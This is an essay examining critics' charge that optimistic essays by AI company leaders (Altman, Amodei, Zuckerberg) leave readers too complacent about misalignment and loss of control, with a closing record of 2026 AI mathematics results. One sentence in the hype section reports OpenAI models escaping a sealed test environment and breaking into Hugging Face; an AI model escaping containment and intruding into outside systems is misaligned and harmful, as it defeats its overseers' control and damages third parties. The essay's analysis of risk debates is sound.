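# The complacency charge against optimistic essays by AI company leaders, 2024–2025

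## The essays, their authors and their claims

Critics who make the complacency charge hold that optimistic essays by the heads of AI companies leave readers less worried about advanced AI, or less willing to act on its dangers, than the risk warrants. Five essays from 2024 and 2025 are the main examples. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote three of them: *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), *Three Observations* (February 2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025.

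All three companies, like Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. The essays range in length from Zuckerberg's 616 words to Amodei's roughly 13,500, and they vary just as much in how fully each author explains why he expects what he promises.

### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer standard. Altman calls AGI a weakly defined term and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Amodei dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", which he defines at some length. Zuckerberg writes about superintelligence without defining it.

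People with short timelines think that AI of this kind will probably arrive within a few years, so they see little time left to research how to control such systems and to pass laws about them. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 can reasonably leave the same dangers to a later generation.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a modern system to score well on a chosen measure rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so what it learns may differ from what they had in mind. Altman gives the example of social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling because they exploit short-term impulses that override what people want in the long term. Someone who opens the app for five minutes before bed may still be scrolling at one in the morning, though nobody at the company meant to keep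 them awake. That person can still delete the app, but the worst case that people fear from superintelligence is a misaligned system so capable that nobody can correct it or switch it off. This is what they mean by losing control of AI.

### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* on his personal site on 23 September 2024. It is about 1,100 words long and assumes no technical knowledge. He begins with things that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents, and he summarizes the history of the field in a single sentence, saying that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, worked, improved predictably as it grew, and received more and more resources. Press coverage focused on his statement that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away. Morris (2024) led with it in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand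 days’*.

Altman begins modestly, predicting AI assistants that carry out tasks such as coordinating a person's medical care, and virtual tutors that teach children any subject, in any language, at whatever pace they need. Eventually each person could have a team of virtual experts. He places fixing the climate, founding a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" further off, and thinks such triumphs will become commonplace. He concedes there will be downsides. His only detailed example is the labour market, where he expects significant change but does not fear that people will run out of things to do.

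The essay's central idea, which recurs in everything Altman later wrote on the subject, is abundance of intelligence and energy. He defines intelligence as the ability to generate good ideas and energy as the ability to carry them out. Both are expensive today, since expert thought costs an expert's salary and anything physical takes power to make or move. In *The Gentle Singularity* he calls them the fundamental limits on human progress, and writes that with both in abundance, and with good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

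The two are also linked, because AI runs on electricity. Altman expects that once machines can build data centres, the cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of the electricity the centres use. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. In a 2022 post recruiting engineers for Helion, a fusion company, he gave the company's goal as electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. If both figures held, one cent would buy the power for about 2,900 queries. His writing therefore stresses construction. In 2024 he warned that without enough chips and power stations, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. In a September 2025 post he set OpenAI the goal of a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

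Altman says little about what else might hold progress back once ideas and energy are abundant. Amodei addressed that question the following month.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's essay is by far the longest of the five, at roughly 13,500 words, or 14,700 with its footnotes. Sherwood News, in *Another AI manifesto just dropped*, gave its length as 14,000 words, and The Verge, in *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia*, gave more than 14,000. Amodei writes that he deliberately left out mind uploading, which he considers almost certainly possible in principle but probably outside the period he is describing. The Verge nevertheless listed uploading one's mind to the cloud among the things he envisions.

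Amodei wrote the essay for readers outside the small community that discusses radical AI futures, whose "sci-fi" tone he thinks puts most people off. The essay is a conditional forecast that describes what would happen if everything goes right, without saying how likely that is. He largely sets aside when powerful AI will arrive, noting only that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

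His definition of powerful AI has six parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use every tool open to a person working remotely, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and work on it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
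- It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces on one, as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In most respects, it goes well beyond Altman's AGI, which only has to match people.

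He then asks how much such a country could get done. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that extra intelligence would add very little. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots, and more intelligence likewise helps only until something else runs short. He lists five possible limits: the time that experiments on cells and animals take, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, laws and habits, and physics. He thinks intelligence finds ways around many of these limits over time, but never around the laws of physics.

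Amodei applies the scheme most fully to biology, a field he has worked in. He credits more than half of its progress to a small number of discoveries, about one a year. These are mainly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that a shortage of talent limits their number. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and they often start as poorly funded side projects. Many also come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at once.

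From this he guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical of a hundredfold increase, or a century's progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and because experiments and equipment take time. Clinical trials worry him less than one might expect. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and detecting a small effect takes a huge study, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

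The results would include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, effective cures for most genetic disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei acknowledges that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list. The tenfold figure is also less well supported than the reasoning around it. CRISPR's history shows that one great discovery lay within reach for decades, but not how many others do now, and Amodei bases his belief that "hundreds" are waiting on his general experience as a biologist. He bases the lifespan figure on the near doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century, which he admits came mostly from saving children and not from slowing ageing.

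Biology and physical health is the first of five areas of benefit Amodei discusses, and he becomes less confident as he moves through the others. He applies the same argument to neuroscience and mental health, and expects cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He is less sure about economic development and poverty, because economies involve people and their institutions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he calls growth of 20% a year across the developing world a "dream scenario". At that rate an economy grows about sixfold in a decade, roughly enough to raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from $2,000 to China's present level.

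Amodei makes no comparable prediction for the fourth area, peace and governance. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy as it favours health, and he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a lead in powerful AI. In the last area, work and meaning, he expects people to find meaning in relationships and in difficult pursuits even where a machine could do better. He thinks that people will keep their economic value for a while, but that in the long run the present economic system will stop making sense. He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of what replaces it and does not claim to know the rest.

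### Altman's essays of 2025

*Three Observations*, dated 9 February 2025, runs to about 1,230 words and focuses more on economics than Altman's other pieces. He still addresses the general public, but much of the essay bears on investment, and a footnote addresses journalists who might infer something about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft from his use of "AGI". His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further step up in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took. That alone would be a reason to expect spending to stop, but Altman answers it with his other two observations, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that the value to society of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore sees no reason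 for the exponential growth of investment to end soon.

As evidence that the cost is falling, he cites a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token (a word or piece of a word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His own rule would give a drop of roughly 20- or 30-fold over the same months. He gives no figures for the claim about value, though his conclusion about investment relies heavily on it.

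Altman bases his promises on cheap intelligence. He asks readers to imagine a software agent with the skill of an engineer a few years into a career, which needs supervision and is surprisingly bad at some things, and then to imagine a million of them, in every field of knowledge work. By 2035, he writes, anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had combined. The price of many goods would fall dramatically, while land and luxuries might become more expensive. But he expects trouble between capital and labour, and suggests giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use.

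*The Gentle Singularity* appeared on 10 June 2025 and is the longest of Altman's three essays, at about 1,740 words. "Singularity" is an old term for the point when machines that improve themselves push technology beyond what people can foresee. Altman writes that the takeoff towards it has already begun, and he describes several feedback loops that drive it. Scientists use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version" of AI improving itself. He argues that progress would obviously look quite different if AI let researchers do ten years of work in one year, or in one month. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Robots, once people have built the first million in the ordinary way, could mine the materials and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres.

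Altman suggests that by 2035, for example, scientists might solve high-energy physics one year and people might begin colonising space the next, or a breakthrough in materials might lead within a year to fast connections between brains and computers. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He expects all this to feel manageable to the people living through it, which is why the title includes the word "gentle".

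### "Personal Superintelligence"

Zuckerberg's text is a letter, signed "Mark" and dated 30 July 2025. *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*, in Windows Central, dates it a day later and says it came out hours before Meta's second-quarter earnings call. Its audience therefore included investors, and also ordinary users, since Zuckerberg made the same pitch on Instagram. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found the Instagram pitch underwhelming.

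In the letter, Zuckerberg reports that Meta has begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and he declares superintelligence "in sight". He mainly promises that everyone will have their own superintelligence, which will know them deeply and help with their goals, creative work and friendships. He expects people to reach it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasts this with an aim he attributes to unnamed others in the industry, who would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". The letter contains no estimates, hardly any explanation of how his vision would come about, and only two sentences on safety. He bases his argument on history, saying that 90% of people farmed to survive 200 years ago, that technology freed most of them to do other things, and that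 superintelligence will carry this further.

### Why the authors' positions mattered

Many people have predicted that machines will bring abundance, but these three leaders were in a position to help bring it about. They saw their companies' systems before the public did and decided what to build next, so their forecasts were partly statements of intent. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim to superintelligence. OpenAI's products already had more than 300 million weekly users. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had the money to build massive infrastructure, and its products reached billions of people.

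Amodei had a different kind of authority, based on his scientific training and his reputation for worrying about AI. Sherwood News described him as a Princeton-trained researcher with a doctorate in biophysics and computational neuroscience, so he had professional experience in the subjects of his two most confident chapters. He had left OpenAI with colleagues over safety concerns to found Anthropic, and by his own account some people took him for a "doomer", which made his optimism harder to dismiss as salesmanship. He returned to the dangers in January 2026 with another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings.

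The authors' positions as company leaders also gave them a financial interest in being believed. When *Machines of Loving Grace* came out, The Verge noted reports that Anthropic was hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation.

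## What the complacency charge claims

Reviewers of the optimistic essays often raise several complaints at once. The complacency charge concerns only readers' urgency, meaning how soon and how strongly they think somebody must act on the risks of AI.

### What complacency is

Someone who is complacent about a risk usually believes it is small, feels no need to act on it, and doesn't act. For example, someone who thinks their house will never burn down feels no need for a smoke alarm and doesn't buy one. But the belief, the feeling and the inaction don't always occur together. One homeowner may think a fire quite likely and still never get round to buying an alarm, while another thinks a fire very unlikely but buys one because the insurer insists. A survey that measures only how worried people are would therefore misjudge both homeowners.

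The philosopher Jason Kawall, in *On Complacency* (2006), describes complacency as a process that begins when a person carelessly overestimates how well they are doing at something. This makes them too satisfied with themselves, so they feel too little desire or obligation to do better, and they do too little as a result. One of his examples is a professor who has taught a course for years and no longer reads anything new for it because she wrongly believes the course is still good enough.

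Kawall writes about how people judge their own efforts, but his account also covers risk. He points out that people can overestimate how much their efforts achieve or underestimate how much the task demands. A minister who believes that a weak AI law will keep companies in check makes the first mistake. A minister who knows the law is weak, but thinks misalignment is so unlikely that a weak law is enough, makes the second.

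He also distinguishes complacency from other reasons for doing nothing. Apathetic people don't care about the problem. Resigned people care but think that further effort will fail, and weak-willed people know they should act and feel guilty that they haven't. An optimistic essay could therefore make a complacent reader relax further but lead a resigned reader, who had assumed that disaster was certain, to start supporting safety laws.

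In Kawall's sense, complacent people are also at fault for their mistaken beliefs. He gives the example of a woman who donates generously to a respected charity, where an employee steals the money. She is wrong to think she has helped anyone, but she isn't complacent. If a famous executive's account of AI is misleading, members of the public who trust it may be in much the same position, and the executive may deserve more of the blame. The complacency charge therefore relies on a looser sense of the word, in which readers are complacent if they end up feeling less urgency than the risk warrants, whoever is at fault. Even in this sense, a reader whose terror was excessive can calm down without becoming complacent.

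### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the charge consists of five premises:

1. The essays reach people whose views matter.
2. The authors present superhuman AI as near and manageable.
3. They give misalignment less weight than it deserves, or less than they themselves give it elsewhere.
4. Readers become less urgent than they would otherwise have been.
5. Lower urgency makes catastrophe more likely.

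The claim about reach would be false if only enthusiasts and investors read the essays, while officials and voters formed their views from other sources. Altman's site shows that about 7,400 visitors upvoted *The Gentle Singularity*, but not who they were. The evidence that the essays entered policy debates is somewhat better. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark attacks Amodei's entente strategy, which he says is gaining ground in American national security circles. However, he also names the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as a proponent, so officials may not have got the idea from Amodei's essay.

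The complacency charge rests partly on the premise that the essays present superhuman AI as near and manageable, which anyone can check by reading them. Altman writes that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid growth and does not oppose AI, also noticed the reassurance. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he took Altman's title to suggest that the impact would be "big but manageable and even mundane". The premise fits Amodei less well, given his caveats about timing and his condition "if everything goes right". A critic can answer that readers forget the "if", but would need evidence about readers to support that claim.

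The complaint about misalignment has two versions. One is that the essays understate the actual danger. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* when he accuses Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine. This version depends on the size of the danger as well as on the text, so proof that the danger is tiny would refute it. Someone who thinks misalignment nearly impossible could find even Altman's few sentences on it excessive.

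In the other version of the charge, critics compare an essay with what its author says elsewhere, which they can do without knowing how large the danger is. For instance, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) described Amodei as deeply worried that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. But he had already written near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. A critic would therefore have to argue that he gave the point too little space, which is a weaker complaint than that he hid it.

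The charge depends most on the claim that the essays make readers feel less urgency, which is hard to test because nobody can observe what the same readers would have thought otherwise. People who had never heard of superintelligence might become more worried on learning that the head of OpenAI thinks it is close. The answer also depends on the comparison, since readers could finish *The Gentle Singularity* more worried than when they started, yet less worried than if Altman had written more frankly about the dangers.

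A researcher could test both comparisons by randomly assigning people to read the essay, a franker version of it, or something unrelated, and then measuring their concern, their support for safety laws and their behavior. If those who read the original scored at least as high as both other groups on all three measures, that would be strong evidence against the premise, which quoting the essay can neither prove nor refute.

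The last premise is about effects in the world. The usual reasoning is that voters and officials who worry less also demand less of AI companies, so the companies spend less on learning to control their systems or release them sooner. The premise would be false if misalignment posed little danger, if companies would do the same safety work whatever the public thought, or if alarm led people to make matters worse.

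The AI Now Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, similarly argues that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them and feeds the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It links this thinking to increasingly aggressive export controls. The institute doesn't measure how much the warnings contributed to these effects, but its argument shows a gap in the complacency charge. More urgency only helps if people respond in useful ways, and some might respond by racing.

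A critic who proves only the claims about the text has therefore not shown that the essays make anyone complacent. But an essay can be misleading even if every reader ignores it, and that may be reason enough to criticize its author.

### How the charge differs from the charge of hype

The charge of hype is that the essays overstate what AI can do. Two days after Altman posted *The Intelligence Age*, Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted his promise of "massive prosperity" with the AI of the time, which still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to build. The AI Now Institute goes further, treating AGI as a sales pitch for investment. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce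 AGI. The survey shows what researchers believed at the time, and later systems could prove them wrong.

Some critics kept making the charge as AI systems became more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later Altman said on a podcast that humanity was now "in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he was wrong.

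A hype critic may hold that the promised AI is not coming at all. If that is right, there will be no superintelligence to lose control of, and readers who feel no urgency about it have judged correctly. Safety critics such as Mowshowitz and Tegmark take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and object to the idea that it will turn out well by default. If a reader of *The Gentle Singularity* decided that superintelligence is a fantasy and stopped thinking about it, a safety critic would consider that reader complacent, while this kind of hype critic would approve.

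Safety critics and hype critics would also want different things from company leaders. Safety critics want them to warn the public more plainly. Some hype critics regard such warnings as part of the advertising, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema, describes the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" as the people who build the systems they warn against. To satisfy both kinds of critic with one revision, Altman would probably have to be less confident that superintelligence is close and say more about what would happen if it came.

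These disagreements reflect a wider division in writing about AI. In a study of manifesto-style texts about AI, Oldenburg and Papyshev distinguish people who emphasize catastrophe from AGI, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who focus on the harm it does today. Safety critics belong with the first group and the AI Now Institute with the critical scholars, although both oppose the accelerationists. The institute makes its own complacency charge, arguing that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. That charge is about neglect of present harms, so evidence that the essays distract officials from those harms would not show that the essays make anyone complacent about misalignment.

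Some critics combine the two positions. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but thinks chasing it can still cause harm, because it leads companies to run reckless experiments when they could be making useful products. He can deny that superintelligence is coming and still want outsiders to intervene, but it would be inconsistent for him to blame Altman for leaving people too relaxed about it.

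Critics can also make both complaints about the same essay, since an author might well exaggerate how capable AI will be and understate how disruptive it will be. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, Zeff (2025) wrote that Altman was "hyping up the promise of AGI" while also "downplaying its arrival". A further complaint, that company leaders wrote these essays to attract money, concerns their motives and could be true whether or not their forecasts are.

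### Two test cases

*The Gentle Singularity* is a hard case for the definition of complacency, because Altman alarms readers about speed and reassures them about the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader used to think there was a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that people would lose control of it if it came. That made a 4% chance of disaster within the decade. Altman persuades the reader that superintelligence is three times as likely to arrive in that time, but that people are only half as likely to lose control of it if it does. The chance of disaster is now 60% of 10%, or 6%. The reader is more optimistic about superintelligence but has more reason to worry about the next ten years. The chance of disaster would fall only if Altman's reassurance cut the chance of losing control by more than two thirds.

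Even then, the figures measure only what the reader believes. Altman gives some reasons to act, since he puts solving alignment first in his plan and wants society to start discussing the limits on AI soon. But he also writes that most of the path ahead is "now lit", which could persuade readers that OpenAI has the problem under control. Readers who relaxed for that reason would be complacent in something like Kawall's sense, because they would be overestimating how well existing efforts meet the need. Others might take his opening claim that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, to mean that it is too late to do anything. A survey that measured only whether readers planned to act would not distinguish these resigned readers from complacent ones.

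Hope can also accompany support for precaution, as in Tegmark's alternative to the entente strategy. He is enthusiastic about what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He expects it to reduce road deaths, improve medicine and make countries far richer. He also wants governments to set binding safety standards for it and to forbid the deployment of AGI until its developers can show, with figures, that it is safe. He compares this to the approval of new drugs and jet engines. Readers whom Tegmark convinces would become more hopeful about AI and more willing to restrict it, so they would not be complacent even if he overestimated the benefits. Kawall describes a similar case, a rich woman who is absurdly proud of giving $1,000 to charity but plans to give $1,500 the next year. She thinks too highly of herself, but she isn't complacent, because she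 still wants to do more.

Amodei hoped for this kind of response. He writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a good future, and that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. By this reasoning, a reader who wants the cures he describes has another reason to prevent a catastrophe. But that reader also has reason to want them quickly, especially if a relative is ill, and might oppose any safety rule that delayed them. Tegmark replies that controllable tools can provide nearly all the benefits while AGI is postponed. Amodei's forecast, however, depends on powerful AI itself, so a reader who accepts it has to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of going ahead.

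## Short timelines described as manageable

Weighing the harm of delay against the risk of going ahead requires some idea of how much time there is. Amodei and Altman both gave dates, and Altman also argued that those years would feel fairly ordinary to the people living through them. Critics object that the essays present superhuman AI as both near and manageable.

### The dated claims

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, then less than 15 months away, though he allowed that it could take much longer. He gave no probability for the early date and acknowledged that many people doubt such AI will arrive soon or at all.

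Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, wrote that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days". The phrase sounds more exact than it is. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Invents Bizarre New Unit of Time*, looked up "a few" in a dictionary and concluded that he could mean anything from 2,000 to 8,000 days. Morris tried 2,000 and 5,000, and told his readers that Altman was not predicting overnight changes. Counting from 23 September 2024, the day Altman posted the essay, gives these dates:

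| Days | Date | Age of a child born on the day of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 19 August 2046 | 21 |

More than 16 years separate the first date from the last. Al-Sibai notes that people mostly use "a few" for two, three or four, which would put the date between March 2030 and September 2035. But Altman also wrote that it might take longer, so he would not be wrong even if it had not happened by the end of 2046.

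Altman is more specific about the next steps in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that 2025 has already brought agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He gives no year for superintelligence, saying only that humanity is close to building it. Mowshowitz thought these predictions bold, but pointed out that they depend heavily on the word "may" and on what counts as an insight or a task.

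### How Altman makes the dates sound ordinary

Altman begins by writing that superintelligence is close, but that the world is so far much less weird than it seems it should be. People still die of disease, and robots don't yet walk the streets. Mowshowitz calls this the calm before the storm. A system can't change much before it is built, so an optimist and a pessimist would both have predicted a quiet 2025, and the quiet is no evidence for either view. He also suspects that things are calm partly because most people don't know what existing systems can do, which he thinks is the main reason there were so few AI-assisted scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks.

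Altman then argues that people quickly get used to AI's advances. People who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel, and people who were amazed by a medical diagnosis soon wondered about the cure. He writes that in the singularity, wonders become routine and then "table stakes", the least that anyone expects. Mowshowitz doubts that most people are used to AI. He had not found time to work out everything the latest models could do for him, and he thinks others cope by taking a few easy benefits and ignoring the rest. Even if Altman is right, his argument shows only that people's expectations adjust, not that they are safe.

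Most of the reassurance depends on a further claim that people can adapt to almost anything. Altman expects people to find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, yet the people who do them find them important. In 2024 he had made a similar point, that nobody wishes they were a lamplighter, and Morris quotes his view that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think. Altman also argues that people would keep a place in the economy because they are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines.

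Mowshowitz replies that people cannot adapt to what kills them. He compares some possible changes to decapitation and adds that a change could also take away the resources people need to survive or compete. History is a poor guide to changes of this kind because every recorded change left survivors.

Mowshowitz's other objection is that superintelligence would not be a tool like earlier ones. After the power loom, people were still the most capable agents and could move to work that looms couldn't do, but a superintelligent system could do the new work as well. He gives the example of chess, where computers overtook human players, and for a while a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, until the human partner stopped adding anything. People still play chess with each other, which fits Altman's remark about caring for people, and Mowshowitz makes an exception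 for work that only counts if a human does it. But people who had only such work left would depend on the machines, or on whoever controlled them, for food and shelter.

The adaptation argument holds up best for the losses that Altman names, such as whole classes of jobs. Someone who loses a job can look for another, and a government that handles the change badly can try again. Loss of control is different, because people adapt by noticing mistakes and correcting them, and by definition nobody could correct a system that had escaped human control. Altman puts solving alignment first in his plan, so he could answer that he promises successful adaptation only if alignment is solved. His "manageable" would then be a conditional forecast like Amodei's, but Altman doesn't label it as one, whereas Amodei does with the phrase "if everything goes right".

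Altman also argues that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. The mathematics is correct. If a system's capability doubles every year, it will gain 31 times its present level over the next five years, whereas it gained slightly less than its present level over the last five. This is true at every point on the curve, so someone who finds the next five years alarming would have been just as alarmed five years ago, and has come through safely. Altman invites readers to recall how the idea of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

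However, the argument assumes that no level of capability matters more than another. Chess computers improved gradually, but human help eventually stopped being useful to them. If AI systems can evade correction once they reach some level of capability, people could infer very little about the years after that point from the years before it.

Altman reassures readers that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did all this in 1000 BCE, so Altman is saying little more than that they will be alive. This is a little unfair to Altman, who goes on to say that in other very important ways the 2030s are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. But Altman closes by hoping that humanity will pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence,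 and Mowshowitz finds it hard not to read this as a request to be left unregulated.

Amodei reassures readers much less than Altman does. He expects friction to slow the change, and cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that regulation or misplaced fear held back. He also expects the effects of powerful AI to be even less predictable than those of past technologies, which is nearly the opposite of Altman's appeal to history. Critics who accuse both men of making the change sound ordinary have a much better case against Altman.

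### An anxious public

Pethokoukis reads Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* more sympathetically, as a well-timed answer to growing anxiety about AI. Amodei had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis guesses that Altman saw a need to change the conversation quickly. Pethokoukis himself leans towards the "gentle" view, because important technologies have historically taken a long time to raise productivity after they leave the laboratory.

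He also says Altman presents superintelligence as inevitable but incremental so that radical change becomes "digestible" and resistance disappears. (Emilio Barkett likewise finds that the essays present AI as inevitable.) A sympathetic reader and a hostile one therefore agree that Altman meant to calm people, but disagree about whether people were too frightened to begin with. Pethokoukis lists worries about jobs and about AI in general, so Altman could have been right to soothe those worries and still have left readers too relaxed about misalignment.

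Nate Silver, the statistician and political commentator, argues that the political effects will not be gentle. Altman's own forecast gives this some support, since he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and a new social contract to emerge through gradual changes that look large only after a few decades. People who lost their jobs would vote in many elections before receiving the full benefit of the new arrangements. One of Pethokoukis's readers commented that AI developers were badly underestimating the "boiling rage" around the technology. That is one person's impression, but if it is widely shared, the years that Altman calls manageable could be turbulent even if every AI system did exactly what its developers intended.

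An angry public is not complacent, at least about its income, but it is less clear whether its anger would improve safety. Voters who want their jobs protected might be satisfied with a tax or a benefit that didn't affect the development of superintelligence.

### Whether a near date is itself a warning

Defenders of the essays can reply that announcing short timelines is itself a warning. If Altman had wanted the public to relax, he could have said that superintelligence was a century away. Some of his critics accept part of this. Mowshowitz begins by thanking Altman for sharing his thoughts, and quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who worries about Altman's description of alignment but appreciates that Altman published it. Pethokoukis quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who said that Altman and Amodei were making bold predictions that people could soon test.

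But a short timeline works as a warning only if readers also know the danger. Passengers told that their plane will land in 20 minutes brace themselves only if they also hear that the landing gear has failed. An official who already knows the arguments about misalignment will treat Altman's "close" as a deadline, while a reader who has never heard them will learn mainly that wonderful new technology is coming soon. So the defence works best for readers who were already worried. It also works better for Amodei, who mentions the risks in his opening paragraph, before he gives any date.

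### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

By the start of December 2026, only about 800 days had passed since Altman posted *The Intelligence Age*, so nobody can yet test his forecast of "a few thousand days". His prediction of novel insights in 2026 came true most clearly in mathematics.

The first major result came on 8 September, with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. An internal OpenAI system produced a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations "blow up", in finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the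 result massive but "not without controversy".

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the first was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn round. Mathematicians had previously proved it only for up to three dimensions. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third was half of another Millennium Prize problem, a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. By December there was also an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore (2026) says in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that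 this solution had thrown the mathematical world into disarray.

Some of these results have been checked more than others. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

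For Yang-Mills, OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, who accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the then-unpublished 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

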